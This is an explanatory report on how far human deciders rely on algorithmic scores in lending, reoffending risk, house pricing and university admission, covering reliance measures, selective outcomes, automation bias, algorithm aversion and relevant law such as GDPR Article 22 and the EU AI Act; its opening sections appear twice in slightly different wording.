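# How far people rely on algorithmic scores in lending, reoffending prediction, house pricing and university admission, and what it does to their decisions

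## The four decisions and what it means to rely on a score

Lenders, courts, house buyers and universities make decisions that depend on future outcomes: whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will reoffend, what a house will sell for, and whether a student will finish the degree. Algorithms now predict these outcomes for individual cases, giving a probability, a risk band, a price or a recommendation. In this report, a *score* is any of these predictions, and the *decider* is the person who sees the score and makes the final decision.

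People making these decisions can usually depart from the score, so how much it influences them is an open question. Researchers disagree over whether people defer to scores too much or too little, and a common belief is that they defer most when the outcome is hardest to predict. Checking that belief takes some preparation, because the four decisions differ in ways that affect what can be measured, and because researchers use "relying on a score" to mean more than one thing.

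### Who decides, and what the score predicts

A loan officer sees an estimate of the risk of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The estimate is a probability or a number on a credit scale, and many lenders set a cut-off. Repayment takes months or years, so the officer learns slowly whether the decision was a good one. An officer can go wrong by approving a loan that turns bad or by refusing someone who would have repaid. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the lender loses money on a bad loan, while a mistaken refusal mostly harms the applicant.

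In the criminal courts, a judge may have to decide whether to release a defendant before trial or detain them. Parole boards face a similar choice about prisoners. The score estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or offend again, and the judge typically sees it as a level such as low, medium or high. The best-known tool is COMPAS, which *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example of algorithmic advice to a judge. The outcome becomes known at the hearing or at the end of a follow-up period. A judge errs by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by detaining someone who would not have offended. Courts have records of re-arrests and missed hearings, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) classes as proxy outcomes. Re-arrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because some people offend without being arrested, and police sometimes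 arrest people who did nothing.

House buyers are mostly amateurs, and the score they are most likely to see is the Zestimate, an estimate of market value from the American property site Zillow. Zillow publishes Zestimates for about 116 million homes, each with an estimated sale range. In the company's example, a Zestimate of $260,503 has a range of $226,638 to $307,394. Zillow warns that a Zestimate is no substitute for an appraisal. The sale price, usually known within months, shows how far off the estimate was in dollars, whereas a loan or bail decision is simply right or wrong. For the buyer, an error means paying too much, or bidding too little and losing the house.

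Zillow's July 2025 figures put the median error of its home-value estimates at 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off it. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, a guide by the Illinois estate agent Firks, gives figures of 1.78% and 7.20% for August 2026. A 7% error on a $400,000 house is $28,000, and about half of the estimates for off-market homes miss by more than 7%.

In university admission, an admissions officer or committee makes the decision. The score may be a predicted grade or an estimated risk that the applicant will not complete the course, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes as an important factor in college admissions. The outcome is not known for years. If the standard is completion, the errors are admitting a student who drops out and rejecting one who would have finished. But few universities select for completion alone,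 so an officer who chooses a riskier applicant with an unusual talent over a safer one may not have made an error. *Artificial or intelligent?*, on selection for medical school, raises what psychologists call the criterion problem: there is no consensus on what a good doctor is, so nobody can say with confidence what an algorithm should predict.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose two people with the same income, debts and repayment history apply for a car loan, and a year later one of them loses a job because the employer closes. Nothing in their files distinguished them, so even with a million more files of the same sort, the lender's model would correctly give both applicants the same probability of default. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, and statisticians call it *aleatoric*.

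*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce. For example, according to Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained*, its house-price estimate is less accurate in neighbourhoods with few recent transactions and for homes with custom features that the model does not take into account. If an owner builds an extension and never reports it, the model values the house without it, and adding that information improves the estimate.

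The uncertainty in real scores comes partly from limited data and partly from variation that more data would not remove, and the decider seldom learns how much comes from each. Zillow explains that a wide sale range may reflect either an unusual home or limited data for the area. In its table for July 2025, the median error for off-market homes ranged from 4.27% in Las Vegas to 11.37% in Pittsburgh, but the table does not show how much of that difference better records would remove. Similarly, a 30% probability of default might be based on thousands of similar applicants, three in ten of whom defaulted, or on so few that it is a poor guess.

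The mixture matters because it limits what a decider can add. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide an algorithm's mistakes into random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect, and systematic errors, which do. If all the errors are random, they argue, a person who cares about accuracy should follow the algorithm every time when it is better on average, and never when it is worse. Picking and choosing gains nothing. Systematic errors are what give a person something to catch, and the unreported extension is a good example, since a buyer who has walked through the house knows about it. The loan officer has no comparable way of spotting next year's factory closure. (The two divisions do not match exactly. A model short of data makes mistakes that more data would cure, but the person looking at the score may be just as ignorant.)

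### Reliance and trust

Reliance here means the degree to which a decision moves toward the score. It is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience but still bases the sentence on it, because there is no alternative or because doing so shifts some of the responsibility. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system behind it.

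*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a scale of trust and belief and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendation. The answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. The experiment did not involve loans, bail, houses or admissions, and the figure could well differ there, but it is a reason to be wary of using surveys to measure reliance. A loan officer who tells an interviewer that the credit model is useless may be approving exactly the loans it rates highly.

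### When the decider and the score disagree

In a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, the officer may form a view before seeing the score. If the view and the score differ, one is right and the other is wrong. The officer then either follows the score or keeps to the first judgement, so there are four possible cases.

| First judgement | Score | Final decision | Name for the case |
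|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the score | Correct reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the score | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct override |

An *override* is a decision that departs from the score's recommendation, and *discretion* is the authority to make one. *Over-reliance* means following a score when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

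The table omits cases where the officer and the score agree from the start. An officer who had already decided to refuse a loan, and then saw a high default risk, would have refused without the score. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measure because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person relied on the algorithm or on their own judgement.

The omission makes a large difference to the numbers. Imagine 100 applications on which an officer and a score agree 65 times and disagree 35 times. The officer switches to the score's answer in 7 of the 35. The final decisions match the score in 72 cases out of 100, which looks like heavy reliance, although the officer switched in only one in five disagreements. An officer who never opened the score would have matched it 65 times. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring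 AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that the final decision is the algorithm's, given that the algorithm and the person's own first judgement differ.

Not all experiments count reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten used an older scheme based only on the algorithm's output and the final decision. Under that scheme, an officer who made a wrong judgement before seeing a wrong score, and then kept to it, is counted as over-reliant even though the score changed nothing. Two experiments in which people behave identically can therefore report different rates of over-reliance.

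The better method needs a record of the judgement a person made before seeing the score, and in working life there rarely is one. A judge, for example, finds the risk level in the file with everything else. Experimenters can ask for an answer, show the algorithm's, and ask again, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, so the cleanest measurements of reliance come mostly from people who do not make such decisions for a living. Studies of real judges and loan officers usually have to infer reliance by comparing decisions made with and without a score.

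A deeper objection to the table is that it evaluates people with hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the algorithm when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect, and adds that the concept is not well defined in the literature. Guo and colleagues think this definition leads to contradictions. A person assisted by an algorithm often does worse than the algorithm would alone, which suggests too little reliance. But when researchers examine the mistakes case by case, most of the loss can come from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as too much reliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing how often people follow the algorithm with how often a perfectly rational person would, given the same information. Someone who follows it more often than that over-relies.

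Because outcomes are noisy, I think an officer who is right at most seven times in ten makes a sound decision by following a score that is right nine times in ten, even in a case where the score turns out to be wrong.

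## The four decisions and what it means to rely on a score

Lenders have to judge whether a borrower will repay, courts whether a defendant will offend again, house buyers what a house will sell for, and universities whether a student will finish the degree. In each of these fields, algorithms now make predictions about individual cases. A prediction may be a probability, a risk band, a price or a recommendation, and this report calls all of these *scores*. The *decider* is the person who sees the score and makes the final decision.

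People making these decisions can usually depart from the score, so how much it influences them is an open question. Researchers disagree about whether people defer to scores too much or too little. A common belief is that people defer most when the outcome is hardest to predict. Checking this belief takes some preparation, because the four decisions differ in ways that affect what can be measured, and because researchers use "relying on a score" in more than one sense.

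### Who decides, and what the score predicts

A loan officer sees an estimate of the risk of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, given as a probability or as a number on a credit scale. Many lenders set a cut-off. Repayment takes months or years, so the officer learns slowly whether the decision was a good one. The officer can go wrong by approving a loan that turns bad or by refusing someone who would have repaid. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a bad loan costs the lender money, while a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

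In the criminal courts, a judge may have to decide whether to release a defendant before trial or detain them. Parole boards face a similar choice about prisoners. The score estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or offend again, and the judge typically sees it as a level such as low, medium or high. The best-known tool is COMPAS, which *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example of algorithmic advice to a judge. The outcome becomes known at the hearing or at the end of a follow-up period. A judge errs by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by detaining someone who would not have offended. Courts have records of re-arrests and missed hearings, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) classes as proxy outcomes. Some people offend without being arrested, and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing.

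House buyers are mostly amateurs. The score they are most likely to see is the Zestimate, an estimate of market value from the American property site Zillow. Zillow publishes one for about 116 million homes and gives a range with each figure. In its own example, a Zestimate of $260,503 has an estimated sale range of $226,638 to $307,394. Zillow also warns that the figure is no substitute for an appraisal. The sale price shows how accurate the estimate was, usually within months. The error is measured in dollars, whereas a loan or bail decision is simply right or wrong. For the buyer, an error means paying too much, or bidding too little and losing the house.

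Zillow's figures for July 2025 show that its price estimates had a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off it. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, a guide by Firks, an Illinois estate agent, gives 1.78% and 7.20% for August 2026. With a median error of roughly 7%, about half of the estimates for off-market homes are wrong by more than $28,000 on a $400,000 house.

In university admission, an admissions officer or a committee makes the decision. The score may be a predicted grade or an estimated risk that the applicant will not complete the course, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes as an important factor in college admissions. The outcome is known only years later. If completion is the standard, the errors are admitting a student who drops out and rejecting one who would have finished. But few universities select for completion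 alone, and an officer who turns down a safe applicant in favour of a riskier one with an unusual talent may have made no error. *Artificial or intelligent?*, on selection for medical school, raises what researchers have called the criterion problem, the lack of consensus on what a good doctor is. Without that consensus, nobody can say with confidence what an algorithm should predict.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

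Suppose two people with the same income, debts and repayment history apply for a car loan, and a year later one of them loses a job because the employer closes. Nothing in their files differed, so the model would correctly give both the same probability of default, even if the lender added a million more files of the same kind. The uncertainty that remains comes from chance in the outcome itself, and statisticians call it *aleatoric*.

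*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce. For example, according to Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained*, the company's house price estimate is less accurate in neighbourhoods with few recent transactions and for homes with custom features that the model does not take into account. If an owner builds an extension and never reports it, the model values the house without it, and reporting it should improve the estimate.

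Real scores mix both kinds of uncertainty, and the person deciding seldom learns how much of each is present. Zillow explains that a wide sale range may reflect either an unusual home or thin data. In its table for July 2025, the median error for off-market homes was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh, but the table does not show how much of that difference better records would remove. Similarly, a 30% probability of default might mean that the model was trained on thousands of such applicants and three in ten defaulted, or that it was trained on hardly any and 30% is a poor guess.

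The mixture matters because it limits what a decider can add. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide an algorithm's mistakes into random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect, and systematic errors, which do. If all the errors are random, they argue, a person who cares about performance should follow the algorithm every time when it is better on average, and never when it is worse. Picking and choosing gains nothing. Systematic errors are what give a person something to catch, and the unreported extension is a good example, since a buyer who has walked through the house knows about it. The loan officer has no comparable way of spotting next year's factory closure. (The two divisions do not match exactly. A model short of data makes mistakes that more data would cure, but the person looking at the score may be just as ignorant.)

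### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision moves toward the score. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience but still bases the sentence on it, because there is no alternative or because doing so shifts some of the responsibility. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

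How much people say they trust a system can differ widely from how much they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a scale of trust and belief and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendation, which means the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. The experiment did not cover loans, bail, houses or admissions, where the figure could well differ. Still, it is a reason to be wary of surveys, because a loan officer who tells an interviewer that the credit model is useless may be approving exactly the loans it favours.

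### When the decider and the score disagree

Suppose an officer makes a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and forms a view before seeing the score. If the view and the score differ, there are four cases, because either the score or the view is right, and the officer either follows the score or keeps to the view.

| First judgement | Score | Final decision | Name for the case |
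|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the score | Correct reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the score | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct override |

An *override* is a decision that departs from the score's recommendation, and *discretion* is the authority to make one. *Over-reliance* means following a score when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

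The table leaves out cases where the officer and the score agree from the start. An officer who had already decided to refuse a loan, and does so after seeing a high default risk, would have refused without the score. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measure because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person relied on the algorithm or on themselves.

Leaving out the cases where the person and the score already agree makes a large difference to measured reliance. Suppose an officer and a score agree on 65 of 100 applications and disagree on 35, and the officer gives way in 7 of the 35, or one in five. The final decisions then match the score in 72 cases out of 100, but that figure overstates reliance, because 65 would have matched even if the officer had never opened the score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024)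 therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the final decision is the algorithm's, given that the algorithm's recommendation and the person's own differ.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten instead used an older scheme based only on the algorithm's output and the final decision. Under that scheme, an officer who was wrong from the start, saw a wrong score and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant, even though the score did not change the decision. Two experiments in which people behave identically can therefore produce different rates of over-reliance.

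The stricter method needs a record of the person's judgement before they saw the score, which rarely exists in working life. A judge, for example, may see the risk level along with the rest of the file. In the laboratory, experimenters can ask for an answer, show the algorithm's, and ask again. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 did this and 20 used lay participants. The cleanest measurements of reliance therefore come mostly from people who do not make such decisions for a living. Studies of real judges and loan officers usually have to infer reliance by comparing their decisions with and without a score.

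A deeper objection to the table is that it judges people's decisions by outcomes they could not have known at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, agreeing with the algorithm when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect, but adds that the concept is not well defined in the literature. Guo and colleagues think this definition leads to contradictions. People with an algorithm's help often do better than they would alone but worse than the algorithm would alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose comparing how often people follow the algorithm with how often a perfectly rational person would, given the same information. Someone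 who follows it more often than that over-relies. Some such correction is hard to avoid when outcomes are as noisy as loan defaults. If a score is right nine times in ten and a loan officer only seven, following the score is a sound decision even in the one case where it turns out to be wrong.

### How far an estimate moves

A buyer's estimate of a house price can move part of the way toward a score, so a count of cases followed and not followed will not do. Eckhardt and colleagues give the usual measure, which comes from research on how people take advice:

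Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. Say a buyer guesses $300,000, the model's estimate is $360,000, and the buyer settles on $345,000. The buyer has moved $45,000 of the $60,000 gap, so the weight is 0.75.

Moving from $300,000 to $345,000 makes the buyer's estimate more accurate if the house sells for more than $322,500, the midpoint between the two guesses, and less accurate if it sells for less. If the house sells for $350,000, the buyer's error falls from $50,000 to $5,000. If it sells for $310,000, the error rises from $10,000 to $35,000. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. A study that reports only an average weight of advice therefore shows how much people moved, but not whether they should have.

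As before, the formula can't measure reliance when the first guess equals the score, because the denominator is zero. When the first guess is close to the score, a small change can produce a large weight. A buyer who starts at $358,000 and ends at $362,000 has a weight of 2, although the change is only about 1% of the price.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of this assumes that someone eventually finds out who was right, but no one does when a loan is refused. D'Amour recalls advising a company, as a graduate student, on the use of machine learning in microlending, with records that came from human loan officers. Where an officer had approved a loan and the model predicted default, the repayment data showed whether the model was right, but where the officer had refused and the model favoured approval, there was no repayment to check. This is the problem of *selective outcomes*, which the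 technical literature calls selective labels. The outcome is visible only for people who were released, lent to or admitted.

If loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and a model would have approved 100 of those 300, the lender's records are equally consistent with all 100 repaying and with all 100 defaulting. The lender also can't assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same paperwork, since an officer may have refused someone over something that never went into the file.

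Bail has the same problem, because researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which gave it this name, uses bail as an example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Researchers can fill some of the gap by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cautions that every method of estimating the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

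House sales largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes. A house that one buyer passes up usually sells to another, and the sale price can be compared with the model's estimate and the first buyer's guess. Homes that never sell are left out of the comparison, and a price depends partly on what bidders believed the house was worth, but these are smaller problems. Missing outcomes are the most serious problem in admissions, because a university never sees how its rejected applicants would have done there, and even if it could, there may be no single right answer to check them against.

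### Doing better than either alone

The usual hope in combining a person with a score is *complementary performance*, which means better decisions than either would produce alone. Guo and colleagues compare the combination with whichever of the two does better alone.

Suppose the officer and the score agree on 65 of the 100 loan applications, and both are right on 45 of these and wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 35, where the score is right on 20 and the officer on 15. Alone, the officer gets 60 right and the score gets 65, so the bar to clear is 65. Now suppose the officer sees the scores and gives way in 20 of the 35 disagreements. If the score is right in all 20, the total is 80. If it is right in only 10, the total is 60, no better than the officer alone. Reliance is 57% in both cases. Guo and colleagues call the harm from relying on the score in the wrong cases "discrimination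 loss" and separate it from the harm of relying too much or too little overall.

Two rates show the difference. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested 46 people online on a disease-classification task. They measured how often participants switched when the advice was right and they were wrong, and how often they held firm when the advice was wrong and they were right. The officer who scores 80 has a rate of 100% on both. The officer who scores 60 switched in 10 of 20 cases and held firm in 5 of 15.

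Nobody should expect 80, since reaching it takes perfect knowledge of when the score is wrong. Where defaults come mostly from bad luck, the best a rational officer could do with the available information may be barely above 65, in which case choosing between following the score and overriding it has little effect on accuracy.

The standard is also hard to check in lending and the courts, because the decision affects which outcomes are observed. D'Amour, commenting on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that a randomised trial can establish how much officers' accuracy changes when they receive a score. Random assignment gives the groups with and without a score the same expected share of would-be defaulters, so the unseen ones cancel out of the comparison. It is harder to establish whether officers with a score beat the score alone, because the score may favour loans that the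 officers refused, and the trial can give only a range for those loans.

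## Three views of how people use scores

Some researchers think loan officers who are free to ignore a default-risk score will defer to it so readily that the human check is a formality. Others expect officers to prefer their own judgement even when the score is more accurate. A third group thinks officers know things that the score leaves out and use them to correct its mistakes. Which view is right matters in law, because courts and legislators often allow scores only if a person makes the final decision.

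### People defer too much

The first view comes from research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms, where psychologists described *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without using available information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a judge only skims the file of a defendant rated low risk. People may also follow the machine's advice against other evidence, as when a judge detains someone rated high risk even though the file shows that the rating is based on another person's convictions.

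In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) applies this research to public agencies. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for a human check. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

Green thinks none of these requirements offers reliable protection. He argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. People, including experts, look less closely at other evidence when they receive an automated answer. Training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. The human check therefore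 misses most errors. It also lets agencies and vendors blame the person who made the final decision, as happened after Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty face-recognition match.

If this is right, two loan applicants with identical files but different scores will get different decisions, even when the file would show that one of the scores is wrong. Telling loan officers to check the score will also make little difference. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

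Green's evidence from the courts is harder to explain by simple deference, because judges in several American jurisdictions regularly override recommendations to release defendants. He counts this as a failure too, since the overrides inflate detention rates and often fall more heavily on Black defendants. More broadly, he claims that people override the wrong cases, rejecting accurate recommendations and accepting inaccurate ones. This problem needs a different remedy from excessive deference. A lender whose officers simply deferred could get better decisions by improving the score, but officers who override the wrong cases will waste part of any improvement. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show in writing that the proposed human check works, and would require public review and approval of that justification.

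### People defer too little

The second view is older. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole with those of simple formulas. The formulas did about as well or better in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula could beat experts even if it gave every factor the same weight. His explanation was that experts know which factors matter but are poor at combining them.

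Formulas can miss exceptional cases, and an expert who knows about one should override the formula. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. However, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

Some arithmetic explains why overriding is so hard to do well. In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right only when the score is wrong. Suppose a score is right in 70 of 100 cases and an officer overrides 20 of them at random. On average the officer corrects 6 mistakes and spoils 14 right answers, so accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. To gain anything, the officer has to pick out cases in which the score is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall. (The threshold shifts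 if one kind of error costs more than the other.)

Research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, tries to explain why people still override scores. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) attributes it to a desire for control, moral or emotional unease, a belief that experts have knowledge no algorithm could use, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people showed a reaction of this last kind, avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err even though it still outperformed the human alternative. A loan officer who remembers the one borrower the model got badly wrong, but forgets a dozen of their own misjudgements, will override the score too often, and in most of those cases following it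 would have worked out better.

Sunstein and Gaffe note that aversion to algorithms is not always a mistake, because there may be a good reason to prefer human judgement in a particular case even where an algorithm generally does better. Many of their examples involve a choice between a person and an algorithm, such as a human investment adviser and an automated one. A loan officer has both the score and the applicant's file, so this evidence only partly applies to lending.

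### Discretion adds something the score lacks

Supporters of the third view think people often know important facts that the model doesn't include. A model uses only recorded data, they argue, while the person deciding can question a caller, hear a defendant or walk through a house. They add that the model predicts something measurable, such as re-arrest, when the decision may have other aims. If people can tell when these gaps matter, they will override the score mostly in cases where it is wrong.

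The best-known evidence comes from child welfare, which is outside this report's four areas but involves decisions similar to those about bail. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model trained on county records. Its first version estimated the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw the higher of the two as a score from 1 to 20.

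In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed decisions from August 2016 to July 2018 and interviewed the workers. They compared staff decisions with a rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no others. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The researchers concluded from the interviews that workers narrowed the gap by assessing each family's situation as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations.

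The county later supplied corrected data. Using it, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff with the tool, so the main result held. But the tool alone, which was right more often than staff with the tool in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%), was right less often in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

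Nobody designed the tool to run without people, and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" for that reason. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before it arrived, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Most of the effect came from high-risk reports, for which the tool recommends investigation by default, and staff also came to differ less from one another. That suggests part of the improvement came from limiting discretion. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the report on the tool's development. The corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used show a smaller change,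 from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after.)

A narrower gap is in any case weak evidence that staff chose their overrides well. If they had reversed three in ten of the tool's recommendations at random, the rate for Black children in the corrected data would have fallen from 67.9% to about 57%, while the rate for white children would have stayed at 50%. The gap would have shrunk to about 7 points, much the same as the real one. Better evidence comes from a technical fault that made the tool display some wrong scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, which required information from somewhere other than the score.

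### What the law assumes

American courts have relied on judges' discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning defeats itself, because a score that may never change a sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

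Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green points out that an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the algorithm's output.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for credit agencies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that the lender decides. The case concerned the German agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.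 The same score can therefore count as a restricted decision with one lender but not with another, depending on how heavily each relies on it.

The Court set no numerical threshold for drawing strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time, but a high rate of agreement can overstate how much banks rely on the score. A similar problem affects several official guidance documents, which Green reports would treat a decision as automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. A lender could avoid that classification by overriding the algorithm more often, but on Meehl and Dawes's argument this would make its decisions worse.

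The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses that it classes as high-risk, which are legal but carry extra duties. The AI Act's *Annex III* covers three of the four uses, though for reoffending the position depends on who uses the score:

| Use | Position in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Credit scores | Listed, except for systems that detect financial fraud |
| Reoffending risk | Listed when law enforcement authorities use the system or others use it for them; a judge's tool may come under a separate entry on help with applying the law to facts |
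| University admission | Listed |
| House price estimates | Not listed |

For admission, the European Commission gives the example of automated systems that evaluate applications, transcripts and test scores to determine eligibility.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. Article 14 has no matching provision on under-reliance. It also emphasizes awareness, although Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify a machine's output.

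Organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before first using credit scoring, lenders must assess how it could affect fundamental rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

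### Where the views part

The three views differ on how uncertainty affects reliance on scores. The first suggests that people rely on a score more in hard cases, because someone with little idea whether a borrower will repay has little judgement of their own to weigh against it. The second suggests that they rely on it less, because even the best score for an unpredictable outcome is often wrong, and people trust a score less after seeing it fail. On the third view, people rely less on a score when they know something it leaves out, such as an unreported extension to a house, but not when the outcome is uncertain only because of chance.

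The views also differ on whether volunteers can stand in for professionals. Green argues that experts show automation bias too. A supporter of the third view can answer that volunteers who read the same few facts as the model have nothing to add, so such an experiment would find their overrides worthless even if professionals' overrides were valuable. Experience does seem to affect how closely people follow scores. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the risk scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. This may be because senior workers know more, or just because they are more stubborn.

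To tell whether people override a score out of knowledge or stubbornness, researchers can check whether the score is wrong more often in the cases people override than in the rest. If it is, the overrides carry information. The fault in the Allegheny tool suggests that they can. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang have examined the question for bail judges, and field experiments in lending offer evidence on loan officers. The second and third views could both be partly right. If a score is wrong in 30% of all cases but in 40% of those an officer overrides, the overrides carry information but still lower accuracy, because the score was right in the other 60% of the overridden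 cases.

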